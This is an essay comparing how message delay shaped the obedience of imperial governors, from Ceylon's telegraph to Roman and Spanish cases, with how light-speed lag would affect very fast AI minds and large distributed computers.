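Conquests and mutinous armies were rare, and most messages between a capital and its governors were routine. *Communicating Empire* (Fletcher, 2012) examined the letters and telegrams between London and the governors of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka. A letter took about a month each way. Historians had often assumed that, because of this delay, London could only judge a governor's decisions after he had made them, and that the telegraph let London make the decisions itself.

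An episode from 1865 shows why people expected so much of the telegraph. A governor had been writing to London about his colony's spending for sixteen months without getting a clear instruction. He sent another letter on 5 December and, on the 10th, his first telegram to London, apparently about the same money. The telegram arrived in six days and the letter in forty-five. According to Fletcher, the governor still didn't get instructions in time, so he went ahead without them.

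After the cable of 1870, a telegram took about four hours, and London and the governor began using telegrams to delay each other's decisions until a letter could arrive. In July 1875 the colonial secretary told the governor to make no judicial appointments until he had heard by the next mail. Ministers could not impose such a delay when Chernyaev marched on Tashkent or when Frere sent his ultimatum to the Zulu king. In February 1876 the governor wired London, "Please do not appoint auditor till you can hear by mail."

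Even so, letters remained the main way of governing Ceylon. Fletcher found hundreds of telegrams in the colonial records but thousands more letters, and clerks treated the telegrams as supplements. The usual format allowed twenty words, which was enough to announce that an engineer had died of snakebite but not to explain a policy, so officials put the same business into a letter afterwards. Two telegrams in 1868 cost about £11 and £21, but the price mattered less than it might have because the colony's treasury paid. The Colonial Office was also slow to adopt the telegraph.

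Even with the telegraph, governors often handled urgent matters themselves. On Sunday 25 March 1883, Catholics and Buddhists fought in Kotahena, a district of Colombo, and a crowd tried to resume the fighting on Monday. The governor telegraphed London on Wednesday, after troops had dispersed the rioters and the town was quiet. He could have had an answer from London during the unrest, but he evidently saw no need to ask. He sent a full explanation by post on 2 April.

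Fletcher concludes that the telegraph did not transform the government of Ceylon. The evidence is good for everyday work, but counting messages is a poor way to measure control. One telegram that stops an appointment may matter more than fifty letters about drains. A governor who knows that London can overrule him by tomorrow may also act more carefully without receiving any telegram, and no archive would record that. Ceylon was also an island with no frontier to push forward, so its governors had little chance to make unauthorised conquests as Chernyaev did. Fletcher's findings and Anderson's can therefore both be right. The telegraph could have made such conquests much rarer while leaving most office work unchanged.

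### Too many messages, and the wrong ones

Fast messages also caused problems, beginning with congestion. In April 1858, when Ceylon's telegraph was new, its superintendent complained about a bulletin of overseas news that had come by steamer to the port of Galle. The bulletin had 623 words, although he had set a limit of 250. Officials needed two hours to prepare it, two to signal it to Colombo and two to copy it out. They finished about an hour before the coach arrived with the newspapers they had taken it from. Urgent private messages that customers had paid for had to wait until the bulletin was sent. He asked the compiler to send "facts only, and not opinions or rumours" in future.

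Ministers could be overloaded in the same way. When a letter took a month, a governor had to settle small questions himself, but with a cable he could ask London. In 1875 the governor of Ceylon wired to ask about the etiquette for a princess's visit. One such question did no harm, but the Colonial Office had a small staff and dozens of colonies to answer. Each small matter referred home took time from larger ones and left the decision to someone who knew less about it. The telegraph also tempted ministers to interfere. Headrick notes that the British and French governments meddled in the running of the Crimean War as soon as they had a telegraph link to it, much as Emperor Xuanzong had used his fast couriers to order Geshu Han out of Tong Pass.

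The telegraph carried alarming rumours as fast as accurate news. On 29 February 1872 a youth pointed an unloaded pistol at Queen Victoria, and the colonial secretary telegraphed Ceylon the next day to head off exaggerated reports. According to Fletcher, the historian Deep Kanta Lahiri Choudhury argues that British rulers in India suffered from "information panic", a term he took from C. A. Bayly. They wanted more information but worried that it would leak, so they built more lines and tightened security, which added to their worries. Bayly thought that the British in India had come to rely more on surveys and statistics and less on local informants, and that this helps explain why the rebellion of 1857 surprised them.

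The telegraph's part in that rebellion is disputed. One British official declared that it had saved India, and Headrick agrees that it was indispensable in crushing the revolt. Choudhury points out that the network was unfinished and barely connected the main northern cities. Fletcher criticises Headrick's books of the 1980s for inferring the telegraph's power from its speed without looking at how officials used it.

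Headrick's 2010 article is more pessimistic about what the telegraph did for the empire. Cables and mail steamers cost too much for the government to keep to itself, so it opened them to the public from the start. Inside India, telegrams were cheap enough for the middle class. The revolt of 1857 had failed largely because it stayed in one part of the country. But when the viceroy announced a plan to partition Bengal in 1904, news of the protests and the boycott of British goods spread by post and telegraph, and people in other provinces joined in. In 1908 the telegraph workers went on strike, and news of the strike spread by telegraph through India and Burma.

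A faster link between London and Calcutta had therefore come with faster links between Calcutta, Bombay and Madras, and the government's opponents used these internal links. It is impossible to say how much of this was due to the telegraph, since Headrick gives equal credit to the railways, the post and the printing press. The independence movement also had causes unrelated to the telegraph, including racial discrimination and the 1919 massacre at Amritsar. But its leaders clearly understood the telegraph's value to both sides. The Indian National Congress used it to keep in touch with its regional offices, and during the Second World War it told its followers to cut the government's wires.

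## What decided whether a distant governor obeyed or rebelled

Delay alone cannot explain both the loyalty of the Spanish viceroys and the disobedience of the Kwantung Army. The table lists the main cases roughly in order of message lag, longest first. Ties to the centre count as strong if a man's property, family or next promotion lay there.

| Who | Message lag | Troops | Control of revenue | Rivals on the spot | Ties to the centre | Able to march on the capital | Outcome |
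|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company governors-general in India, to 1805 | 21 months or more | A large army | Yes | A council, which he could overrule from 1786 | Strong | No | Unauthorised wars |
| Spanish viceroys in America | 10 months to 2 years | Yes | No, treasury officials answered to Spain | Judges, treasurers, bishops | Strong | No | Loyal |
| Royal governors in North America, 1775 | 3 months or more | Few outside Boston | No, assemblies voted the taxes | Elected assemblies | Strong | No | Loyal, but colonists revolted |
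| Roman frontier commanders, 68–69 and 193 | 5–17 weeks | 1–4 legions | No, procurators held the money | Procurators | Strong | Yes, in 5–19 weeks | Usurpation |
| Chernyaev, 1864–65 | 2 months or more | A small force | No | None, and his superiors were a month away | Strong | No | Unauthorised conquest |
| Frere, 1878–79 | 5 weeks or more | Yes | Little | The government of Natal | Strong | No | Unauthorised war |
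| An Lushan, 755 | About 12 days | About 164,000 men | Yes | None known | Weak | Yes, in 7 months | Usurpation |
| Governors of Hebei, after 763 | About 12 days | Yes | Yes | Their own officers | Weak | Sometimes | Close to secession |
| Kwantung Army officers, 1931–32 | Hours | 10,400 men | No | A few consuls | Strong with the army, weak with the cabinet | No | Unauthorised conquest |

### Why the longest delays went with loyalty

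The Company's governors-general and the Spanish viceroys had the longest delays of the governors compared here, and none of them rebelled. The governors who did revolt could all exchange letters with the capital in about four months or less. These few famous cases are enough to reject a rule that long delays cause revolts, but they cannot prove that short delays cause them.

Unauthorised wars and conquests occurred at almost every lag in the table, from the Company's 21 months to the Kwantung Army's few hours. Anderson's figures suggest that a telegraph station made such conquests much rarer, so delay probably matters for this lesser kind of disobedience. Revolt required other conditions, which depended on whether the rebel wanted to take over the central government or break away from it.

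A usurper needed an army that could reach the capital. An empire with a dangerous land frontier had to keep its best troops there, and those troops could march home along the same roads as the couriers. The ocean that delayed a Spanish viceroy's letters also kept his soldiers from reaching Madrid. Geography therefore explains much of the pattern without any appeal to delay. However, not every governor who could march on the capital rebelled. Corbulo had four legions within eight weeks' march of Rome, and he gave up a conquest when Claudius told him to.

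A governor who wanted to secede needed money of his own and followers who meant to stay. The governors of Hebei had both. Wellesley had an army and the revenues of Bengal, but he and his British officers expected to retire to Britain, so an independent India would have been little use to them. Strong ties to the centre did not always make a governor obedient, however, since they also led ambitious Roman commanders to try to seize power in Rome.

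### Why the English crown shared power with colonists

The Spanish crown used other royal officials to control its viceroys. The English crown had too few officials in America to do that, so it relied on the colonists instead. In *Agents of Empire*, Gailmard explains this as a principal's response to agents it could not watch.

In 1600 the English state had no policy of founding large settlements overseas. Merchants wanted to trade and settle there, but only the monarch could grant the powers they needed, such as the right to claim land for the crown and govern its subjects. The crown stood to gain customs duties, but it knew very little about which colonies could be profitable. Finding out was expensive and risky, so the crown left the cost to the colonisers. In return, it promised them long-term and nearly complete control of their internal affairs and asked for only a small share of the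 output. The colonisers could rely on this promise because the crown made it in letters patent, formal grants that English courts would enforce against the crown.

But a governor with so much freedom could exploit the other colonists, keep the profits and provoke unrest that the crown would have to handle. Officials in London could not catch him, but the colonists saw what he did and had reason to object. The crown therefore required him to share the power to tax and make laws with an appointed council or an elected assembly.

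To illustrate the bargain with invented figures, suppose planters ship £100,000 of tobacco a year and the crown takes 5 per cent in customs, or £5,000. A governor who can tax as he likes takes £20,000 for himself. The planters respond by growing less, shipments fall to £60,000, and the crown's customs fall to £3,000. London may not learn why for a year, and then mostly from the governor. If the governor needs an assembly's consent, the planters vote the tax down, and the crown keeps its £5,000 without having to pay an inspector.

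But the same assembly can also vote down a tax that the crown wants. By the late seventeenth century the crown wanted more control, and it came to appoint the governors of most colonies and review their laws. Merchants and planters had grown powerful under the old rules and resisted changes to them. The new royal governors were also agents with their own interests, and in several colonies the assembly voted their salaries. Gailmard calls the result a self-reinforcing bundle of institutions, because each part made the others harder to remove. These institutions left the crown with far less power over the colonies than it formally had.

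Gailmard argues that English law did not oblige the monarch to provide any particular institutions in overseas dominions, and that the crown could have governed them without local consent. This is a good legal answer to the objection that English settlers took assemblies with them as part of their inheritance, leaving the crown nothing to decide. He also points out that the structure varied little between colonies with very different resources and death rates. It is harder to tell whether ministers reasoned in these terms, since Gailmard accepts that nobody planned the empire as a whole and treats the crown, for simplicity, as a single decision-maker.

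The comparison with Spain supports at least part of the argument. The judges who deposed the Marquis of Gelves in Mexico owed their posts to the king and went on governing in his name, while the members of an American assembly owed their seats to local voters. Either body could restrain a governor, but an assembly could also replace the king's government with its own.

### Loyal governors, rebellious colonies

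*British Military Leadership and Provincial Loyalty* (Kotlik, 2021) counts nineteen British provinces in North America in 1775, six of which stayed loyal. All nineteen were weeks from London by sea. Massachusetts rebelled, but Nova Scotia, its neighbour across a stretch of water, did not.

Most American colonial governors did not rebel, and their loyalty followed how they had got their jobs. According to *Royal Government in America*, proprietors still held Pennsylvania and Maryland, while Connecticut and Rhode Island elected their own governors. The crown appointed the governors of most of the other colonies. The State of Connecticut's *Governor of the Colony of Connecticut, 1769-1776* records that Jonathan Trumbull, Connecticut's elected governor, was the only governor of an English colony to side with the colonists. He stayed in office until 1784, first as governor of the colony and then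 of the state.

Elected governors did not always support the rebels, though. In Rhode Island, Governor Wanton refused to raise an army against the British in Boston or to commission militia officers. The assembly decided, without impeaching him, that he was no longer governor and let a man named Cooke take over his duties, according to American Revolution Podcast (2018). Wanton stayed in the colony as a neutral private citizen. The evidence is limited to two elected governors, of whom one rebelled and the other abstained.

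John Wentworth of New Hampshire stayed loyal to Britain even though he had the local ties that capitals usually feared. He had been at Harvard with John Adams, later a leader of the revolution, and he was popular. In late 1774 he hired local carpenters to build barracks for British soldiers in Boston, which badly damaged his standing. The following year he tried to pack the assembly with friends, and one morning he found a cannon pointing at his front door. According to *The Last Royal Governors of the American Colonies* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2022), he and his family fled to a fort protected by a British warship, then left with the ship for Boston. He later went on to Halifax.

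James Wright of Georgia was the only governor to regain his colony. Rebel militia imprisoned him in January 1776, and he escaped to a warship. He returned in July 1779, after British troops had taken Savannah. According to the American Battlefield Trust's *Colonial Governors*, his authority was never secure outside the main towns. It ended when the British left in 1782.

These men obeyed the king, but most had neither the troops nor the money to make anyone else obey him. A capital could therefore choose reliable governors and still lose their provinces. The governors also had little temptation to rebel, because the colonists already had leaders and were not offering to make the king's appointees their rulers.

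### Whether salaries bought loyalty

Britain later gave settler colonies more self-government and paid its governors well. In the working paper *The Agency Problem of Empire*, Hill uses the salaries that the Colonial Office reported to Parliament between 1864 and 1911 to study which of the two kept the governors obedient.

Economists call pay above what a person could earn elsewhere an efficiency wage. The extra pay gives him something to lose if his employer dismisses him. Leaving out interest, which Hill includes, the threat is worth

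F = B × (n − x)

where B is the extra pay per year, n is the number of years he could expect to serve if he behaved, and x is the time he stays in his post, still drawing his salary, after his superiors detect the offence. Slow messages make x longer and the threat weaker, so a distant governor needs a larger premium. When the telegraph arrives, x shrinks and the Colonial Office can pay less for the same deterrent.

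Hill compared governors' pay in each colony before and after it got a telegraph link to London. He argues that the comparison is fair because a cable ship connected colonies in the order it passed them, not according to how badly their governors behaved. Across 2,581 yearly observations, pay was about £34 lower with the telegraph, but the difference was not statistically significant. He concludes that the Colonial Office did not use salaries to control its governors.

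The formula suggests a more cautious conclusion, because this version of the theory predicts only a small cut in pay. Before the telegraph, a mail steamer took about six weeks to reach the Cape, so x might be a quarter of a year. For a governor with a premium of £1,000 a year and ten years left to serve, the threat was then worth £9,750. If the telegraph cuts x almost to zero, a premium of £975 gives a threat of the same value, so the expected saving is only £25 a year. Hill's margin of error runs from a fall of about £93 to a rise of about £25, which rules out a large cut but not one this small.

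Hill also tests whether governors in unhealthy colonies earned more, as they should have if the premium was meant to deter, because they had fewer years of future pay to lose. They earned somewhat less. But salaries went with the post, and Xu (2017), in *The Costs of Patronage*, finds that colony size explains about three quarters of the variation in salaries. Large, rich colonies may have paid more regardless of what London thought about deterrence. Hill also reports that governors earned considerably more than comparable officials in Britain, which may have made them careful about losing their posts even if nobody adjusted salaries for that purpose.

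Hill thinks settlers were the real restraint on governors. The Colonial Office could give settlers control of domestic policy, which made them what economists call residual claimants, the people who gain or lose by how well a job is done. They then bore the consequences of a bad governor's mistakes and had the means to resist him. The Colonial Office granted this "responsible government" to Nova Scotia in 1848, the Cape in 1872 and Natal in 1893, among others, but gave the few Europeans in the Gold Coast much less say. Hill argues that settlers who planned to stay wanted stability, while merchants out for quick money might have provoked a revolt.

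His evidence here is the order in which colonies gained self-government, which fits his theory but also fits simpler ones. Large settler populations were better able to demand self-government, and rebellions such as Canada's in 1837 often preceded concessions. Frere's war also fits the theory poorly. The Cape had governed itself for six years when Frere, its governor, prepared to invade Zululand, but it did not control foreign policy. Hill lists pressure from colonists who wanted cheap land among Frere's possible motives. The war cost Britain £4.9 million, so settlers could gain from a governor's misconduct while British taxpayers paid much of the cost.

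Settlers could also win a governor over. Hill cites evidence that governors argued for cheap loans to their colonies, were reluctant to insist on repayment and opposed making the colonists pay for their own defence. The Colonial Office apparently accepted this in order to keep the colonies in the empire. Africans and other subjects without votes had no comparable influence over a governor.

### Governors with friends in London

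Rulers have often preferred to send relatives and friends to distant posts, hoping they would be more loyal. Xu tested this on 456 governors of 70 British colonies between 1854 and 1966. Until 1930 the colonial secretary, the minister in charge, could appoint whomever he liked.

Xu counted a governor as connected to the minister if both were aristocrats, both had attended Eton, both had attended Oxford or Cambridge, or they were within sixteen steps of each other on a family tree. Xu concedes that such distant relatives need not have known each other, and assumes only that they were more likely to have social ties than two unconnected men.

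Ministers lasted about three years on average, while a governor's term was six. A change of minister could therefore give a governor a connection in London, or take one away, while he stayed in the same colony. About one governor in five gained or lost a connection during his career. Xu compared each of these men with himself, with and without a connection, which removes the effect of fixed differences in talent.

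Governors earned about 10 per cent more while they were connected, because they got better posts. They also raised about 4 per cent less revenue than they did in the same colony when they were not connected. Most of the shortfall was in customs duties, and connected governors granted more exemptions from trade taxes. They invested less, newspapers associated them with more unrest, and they received fewer public honours.

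Xu argues that a governor without connections had to earn his next post by his results, while a connected governor would probably get one anyway. At least for this empire, the revenue figures count against the opposite possibility, that connected governors worked harder because their own prospects depended on their patrons' success. But the figures measure performance by London's standards, and some of the people who paid less tax may have been content.

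In 1930 the Warren Fisher reform put appointments under an independent board, and the gaps in both pay and revenue disappeared. The reform may not be the only cause, because the Depression and a new policy of colonial development came at about the same time. But it seems unlikely that either of those would have ended the advantage governors got from social ties to the minister, such as having been at Eton together.

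*Her Majesty's Aid* (Queralt, 2024) describes what looks like the other half of this change. It covers twelve African colonies between 1929 and 1969, when London gave development grants on condition that the colonies raised matching taxes. Career officials who shared London's aims had replaced the patronage governors, and their promotion depended on meeting those conditions. A one-standard-deviation increase in aid, which is fairly large for this data, raised colonial taxation by about five percentage points.

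Most of Xu's connected governors served when London could telegraph them, and every governor had to send in standard annual accounts, so ministers had plenty of information about the missing revenue. This does not bear directly on revolt, but it suggests that officials can be tied to the centre in two different ways. An official who has to earn his next post has a reason to work for his superiors, while one with a powerful friend may be loyal to the empire and still neglect his job.

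### Rebellion near the capital

Modern data make it possible to separate the effects of distance from those of slow messages. Campante, Do and Guimaraes (2015), in *Capital Cities, Conflict, and Misgovernance*, studied where civil conflicts occurred in an age of telephones and radio. They start from the idea that a crowd outside the palace threatens a ruler more than the same crowd in a remote province. The ruler can therefore keep distant people quiet with smaller concessions. Satisfying people nearby takes larger ones, so he accepts a higher risk of conflict there.

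They divided the world into cells half a degree across and recorded which ones lay in a conflict zone each year from 1989 to 2008. In relatively undemocratic countries, halving the distance to the capital raised the chance of conflict by 2.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 13.1 per cent. They found no such link in more democratic countries. When a country moved its capital, or new borders gave an area a different capital, conflict became more likely in places that were now closer to it.

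The link held for fights over who controlled the government but not for fights over territory, which are mostly attempts to secede or win autonomy. In a study of Africa that the paper cites, separatist conflict was more likely far from the capital and near the borders. This is roughly the division between Roman usurpers and the governors of Hebei, and it appears even in countries where a message takes seconds.

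The conflict zones used by Campante and colleagues are imprecise. Each is the smallest circle that contains all of a conflict's recorded battles, so it can include quiet places, and battles in thinly populated areas may go unrecorded. The missing battles would exaggerate the link with the capital. Campante and colleagues argue that including quiet places probably has a larger effect and makes the link look weaker, but they cannot test this.

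Campante, Do and Guimaraes also asked how rulers behave when most of the population lives far away. An earlier version of their paper, *Isolated Capital Cities and Misgovernance* (2013), measures isolation by how far a country's people live from its capital on average, using a logarithmic scale and adjusting for the country's size. Among undemocratic countries, those with isolated capitals had less effective, less accountable and more corrupt governments, but they were no less stable. These countries were also no slower to return letters sent to non-existent addresses, which suggests that the problem was not simply a weak state.

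Protection can let a ruler take more for himself, but taking a lot also gives him more reason to seek protection, so the cause could run in either direction. Louis XIV left Paris for Versailles after rebellions in his youth. The American Economic Association's *Violent protests and distant leaders* (2019) counts seventeen permanent moves of a capital since the First World War. Campante and colleagues say they could not find a natural experiment to separate the two effects.

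Some of this applies to empires. For a farmer in Bengal, London was about as isolated as a capital can be, and no riot in Calcutta could frighten Parliament the way a Paris crowd frightened French kings. This isolation may have made it easier to tax him heavily. But Britain had elections at home and ruled India without them, so it does not fit neatly into either of the study's groups. The rebels in the modern data are also mostly people outside the government who have to build a force before they can threaten it, whereas Severus already commanded three of the emperor's legions. So the study is better evidence about the crowds and settlers who rose against governors than about the governors themselves.

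### The governors nobody wrote about

Most governors served their terms and went home, and historians had little reason to write about them. A list of famous cases therefore makes revolt look far more common than it was. This bias matters less when comparing near provinces with distant ones, provided chroniclers overlooked the same share of revolts in both.

Writers probably did not record near and distant revolts equally well. A commander who reached Rome became part of its history, while a failed plot on a remote frontier might leave no trace. If ten governors near the capital and ten far from it revolted, and writers recorded nine of the near revolts and four of the distant ones, readers would wrongly conclude that the nearer governors were more than twice as rebellious. This error would produce the pattern in the table, so although the table does not support the simple claim that distance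 encouraged revolt, it does not show that being near the capital did. The problem is less of a worry for the Spanish viceroys, because a revolt by one of them would have been hard to miss.

Quiet obedience is also hard to interpret. A governor may have obeyed because he agreed with his orders, because he was afraid, or because nothing during his term tempted him to disobey. Xu's data are unusually good in this respect, since the Colonial Office List included dull governors as well as notorious ones, but his measures of their conduct do not include revolt.

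Capitals also did not assign governors to posts at random. Xu found that before 1930 connected men tended to get the larger colonies closer to London, and Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage* adds that those colonies were healthier for Europeans. Governors in the remotest posts therefore tended to have weaker connections. Elsewhere, Spain wanted a man it could trust when it sent La Gasca to Peru, while Li Linfu wanted generals who could not become his rivals.

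Rulers also adjusted the restraints to the distance, as Spain did with its end-of-term trials, so comparing near and distant governors does not isolate the effect of delay. The viceroys stayed loyal under long delays combined with rival judges, short terms and the prospect of a trial. Their loyalty does not show what they would have done without those restraints.

A complete list of governors, with their powers and how each term ended, would allow a fairer comparison. But for many Roman provinces, historians do not even know the governors' names.

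## Light delay measured in an AI's thinking time

In 1870 a telegram from London to Bombay took six hours. Light could make the round trip in about a twentieth of a second, and no signal can travel faster. A person would hardly notice that delay, but an AI that thought a million times faster than a human could do thirteen hours' worth of human thinking before the answer came.

### The formula

The speed-up factor is how many times faster than a human an AI is assumed to think. Multiplying the message lag by this factor gives the subjective delay, which is the length of the wait in units of the AI's own thinking. Light sets the shortest possible lag, so:

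subjective delay = 2 × distance ÷ speed of light × speed-up factor

Two points on opposite sides of the Earth are about 20,000 kilometres apart along the surface, so a question and its answer travel 40,000 kilometres. Light, at 300,000 kilometres a second, takes 0.133 seconds to cover that distance. For an AI that thinks a million times faster than a human, this is equivalent to 133,000 seconds, or about a day and a half. The delay matters because of how much the AI could work out, decide and do before it hears back, whether or not it feels bored or impatient.

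The table assumes a million-fold speed-up. Its one-way delays for the Moon (1.28 seconds) and Mars (186 to 1,342 seconds) come from *Legible Consensus* (Mason, 2026), a study of computer networks in space.

| Between | Distance | Message lag | Subjective delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ends of a large building | 300 m | 2 microseconds | 2 seconds |
| London and Bombay | 7,200 km | 0.05 seconds | 13 hours |
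| Opposite sides of the Earth | 20,000 km | 0.13 seconds | 1.5 days |
| The Earth and the Moon | 384,000 km | 2.6 seconds | 30 days |
| The Earth and Mars, at its nearest | 56 million km | 6 minutes | 12 years |
| The Earth and Mars, at its farthest | 402 million km | 45 minutes | 85 years |

These are minimum times, because light travels about a third slower in glass fibre than in space, cables do not run straight, and equipment along the way adds delay. A real exchange across the world often takes 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, which would be two to three and a half days for the fast AI.

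The millionfold speedup is an assumption based on clock rates, which are a poor measure of thinking speed. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Henson infers from human reaction times that the brain runs at about 200 cycles a second, and notes that even slow computer hardware runs at 200 million. Today's language models run on chips faster than that, yet they write far less than a million times faster than people.

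### How far a 2026 model gets in one round trip

Language models write in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the model, released in September 2026, at 62.2 tokens a second. At that speed, it writes about eight tokens, or six words, during one round trip across the Earth. A person needs two or three seconds to say six words, so by this rough measure the speed-up factor is about twenty.

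Some systems are much faster. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) describes a test of a single session. At 848 tokens per second, that session would produce 113 tokens in one round trip. Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026) reports that Xiaomi passed 1,000 tokens per second with a trillion-parameter model, which would produce at least 133 tokens, or a short paragraph, in the same time.

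An AI's independence depends on how long a whole task takes compared with the lag, just as a governor's depended on how long a crisis lasted. In late November 2026, the top-scoring model on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* took 41.5 minutes per task. A supervisor on the other side of the world could exchange more than 18,000 messages with it in that time, so distance on Earth gives today's models practically no independence.

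When Mars is farthest from Earth, an answer takes 45 minutes, so even without any further speed-up, the same model would finish an average task of this kind before the reply to its first question arrived.

### Where an AI would wait as long as a governor

The formula also gives the distance that would produce a given lag. A five-month lag, like the one between St Petersburg and the Amur in 1850, is about 13 million seconds. For a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human, the equivalent lag is 13 seconds of real time, in which light travels nearly four million kilometres. Since the lag covers a round trip, the two ends would have to be about two million kilometres apart.

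| Historical exchange | Message lag | Distance giving a million-fold mind the same delay | Compared with the distance to the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| London and Bombay by cable, 1870 | 12 hours | 6,500 km | 0.02 times |
| Fanyang and Chang'an, 755 | About 12 days | 155,000 km | 0.4 times |
| Cologne and Rome, urgent post | 25 days | 324,000 km | 0.8 times |
| Cologne and Rome, ordinary post | 50 days | 650,000 km | 1.7 times |
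| The Amur and St Petersburg, 1850 | 5 months | 2 million km | 5 times |
| Mexico City and Spain, 1770–71 | 294 days | 3.8 million km | 10 times |
| Calcutta and London, under sail | 21 months | 8.3 million km | 22 times |

The distances that match the longest imperial lags fall in a nearly empty part of the solar system, beyond the Moon but far closer than Mars. The James Webb Space Telescope, about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, is a better match than either. An AI there, thinking a million times faster than a human, would experience a wait of nearly four months for an answer from the Earth, about as long as Commodore Lambert would have waited in Burma in 1852.

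These distances depend on the speed-up factor. If an AI thought 1,000 times faster than a human, the delay to Mars would be between four days and a month, depending on where the planets were. A five-month delay to Mars would require a factor between 5,000 and 35,000, again depending on the planets' positions. For a five-month delay across the Earth, an AI would have to think about 100 million times faster than a human.

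### Is the Earth like the Roman Empire?

Some futurists have compared a planet of minds sped up a million-fold to the Roman Empire, or to America before the telegraph. They divide the time a message takes by the time a brain needs for one basic step, which is roughly a thousandth of a second for a human. This ratio was more than a billion when messengers needed months to cross a continent, and it is in the hundreds with modern networks. A million-fold speed-up would raise it to about 100 million, which they match to the Roman and pre-telegraph eras.

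But 100 million steps of a thousandth of a second take only 28 hours. Even with a slow network the lag would be two or three days, whereas the fastest Roman couriers needed 25 days for an exchange with Cologne. That is about two billion steps, more than twenty times too many for the comparison to hold. For the Amur in 1850, the lag was about 13 billion steps.

A lag of a day and a half falls between those of the two telegraph routes to India, which were about twelve days by the Ottoman land line and twelve hours by the cable. By ordinary post, Rome had the same lag with a town less than forty miles away. The comparison with Rome becomes reasonable when the Moon is included. At a billion-fold speed-up, the lag on Earth alone would be more than four years, longer than any in this history.

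Henson asks how much delay a society can tolerate before it breaks up into smaller units. He thinks the Roman Empire broke up partly because its communications failed, but he is not sure that such examples apply to a society of fast minds.

Some of his figures are wrong. For a million-fold speed-up, he gives round-trip delays of three days to the other side of the Earth and two months to the Moon, both about double the correct values. He correctly calculates that light circles the planet in 2/15 of a second, but that is already the round-trip time to the far side, so the delay is a day and a half. His largest error is for a computer on the far side of the Earth's orbit, about 300 million kilometres away. He gives a delay of 2,169 years, but light takes about 2,000 seconds to get there and back, so the answer is 63 years. His figure of 20 million years for a spacecraft ten light years away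 is right.

The correction matters because two thousand years is clearly too long a lag for a single polity, as Henson judges, while sixty-three years is less clearly so, although it is more than thirty times the longest lag in the table of historical exchanges. Spain held its American provinces for nearly three centuries with lags of up to two years, so that empire's breaking point, if it had one, was beyond two years. For a mind running a million times faster than a human's, a two-year lag corresponds to a distance of about 9.5 million kilometres.

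### Henson's crowded sphere

Henson expects fast minds to crowd together instead of spreading through space. He allows them a round-trip delay of two subjective seconds, about the most that people tolerate on the telephone. Minds sped up a million-fold would have to stay within 300 metres of one another. He imagines them on the surface of a sphere 300 metres across, placed deep in the ocean for cooling. At a hundred minds per square metre, it would hold about 28 million.

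Every tenfold increase in speed reduces the sphere's diameter to a tenth and its surface area to a hundredth. A community running at 100,000 times human speed could have 2.8 billion members, but one running at 100 million times could have only 2,800.

A small example of such crowding already exists. Henson quotes the technologist Kevin Slavin, who described trading firms hollowing out buildings in Lower Manhattan to put their computers near where the internet cables come in. Their programs could lose a trade by being five microseconds late, the time light takes to travel 1.5 kilometres.

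Traders have to be close together because the first order to arrive wins. Most cooperation doesn't depend on speed in this way, and Madrid governed Mexico City without live conversation. A reader of Henson's article pointed out that Magellan's backers would not have sat idle during his expedition's three-year absence, and that a fast mind could run many projects at once. Each answer would take just as long to arrive, but a long subjective delay need not be wasted. Henson's sphere is therefore better understood as the limit for live conversation than for a society.

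### A slow whole with fast parts

Anders Sandberg's *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999) divides the time a signal needs to cross a system by the time the system needs for one basic step. In the human brain, signals travel about a tenth of a metre at about 100 metres a second, so crossing it takes a thousandth of a second. One neural step takes about as long, so the ratio is about one. In a brain the size of the Earth with parts as fast as a computer chip, the ratio would be many millions, so each part could take that many steps before a signal arrived from the other side.

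One solution is to slow the parts down. Sandberg calculates that a mind working at human speed could be spread over about 30,000 kilometres before light delay slowed it, since the human mind as a whole takes a tenth of a second or more to act. By the same reasoning, a mind running a million times faster could be only about 30 metres across.

The other solution is to build the mind in layers, as the brain seems to be built. Fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement without waiting for the rest, and slower systems above them step in when necessary. People still experience themselves as a single mind, and often credit their conscious selves with actions that a lower level began a few hundred milliseconds earlier. Sandberg conjectures that more layers could keep a much larger mind unified.

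He develops the idea in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, which considers planet-sized computers. If all parts of an Earth-sized computer had to stay synchronised, it could run at only about 25 cycles a second. But it could be divided into subsystems that each stay synchronised internally and exchange messages on a slower timescale. The universe might then seem to move at a convenient speed for the civilisation as a whole but seem frozen to its individual members.

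Suppose each subsystem fits inside one building and runs a million times faster than a human. The planet as a whole makes a decision only after ten exchanges between its most distant parts, which takes 1.3 seconds. That would seem quick to a human observer, but it would be about fifteen days for the subsystems, which would have handled everything urgent themselves in the meantime. Message lag split the work between Spain's kings and their viceroys in much the same way.

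Sandberg's hierarchy lets a large system be fast and remain a single system, but only if most of its work is local. If the subsystems constantly needed each other's latest results, they would spend nearly all their time waiting.

### One mind or a federation

In June 2025 about 25 people from astronomy, engineering, computer science and other fields met at MIT to discuss "Dyson Minds", hypothetical machine intelligences that would draw their power from the surroundings of giant black holes. They wanted to work out what telescopes should look for. Curtis, Adams and colleagues report in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026) that latency may matter more than power supply in determining whether such a system is one coherent mind or a looser federation of smaller ones.

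Light would take about ten minutes to travel between the parts of an AI running on a swarm of computers around a star like the Sun, and days to years around a giant black hole. Packing the computers closely together would shorten the delays and keep the AI more unified, but a small swarm catches less energy.

Curtis and colleagues propose much the same solution as Sandberg. Large minds may need several "rates of cognition", with fast controllers near the equipment, a few coordinators for each ring of computers and one very slow layer for the whole. Over time, the slow layers could shape the goals and incentives of the fast ones. The parts would do as much as possible with what they had nearby and combine their results only when necessary, an approach the report calls "map locally, reduce rarely".

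The report also suggests sending large amounts of data by courier. A radio link carrying a few gigabits a second needs many hours to send ten terabytes, about the contents of one large hard drive. If the data were stored densely enough, loading it onto a spacecraft and letting it drift to its destination could be as quick. In the report's example, light takes 3.3 years to travel from the centre to the edge of the swarm, and an orbit takes about 30,000 years. Even so, the spacecraft would be as fast as the radio for about a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes. Urgent short messages would go by radio and everything else by spacecraft, much as the governors of Ceylon used telegrams and letters.

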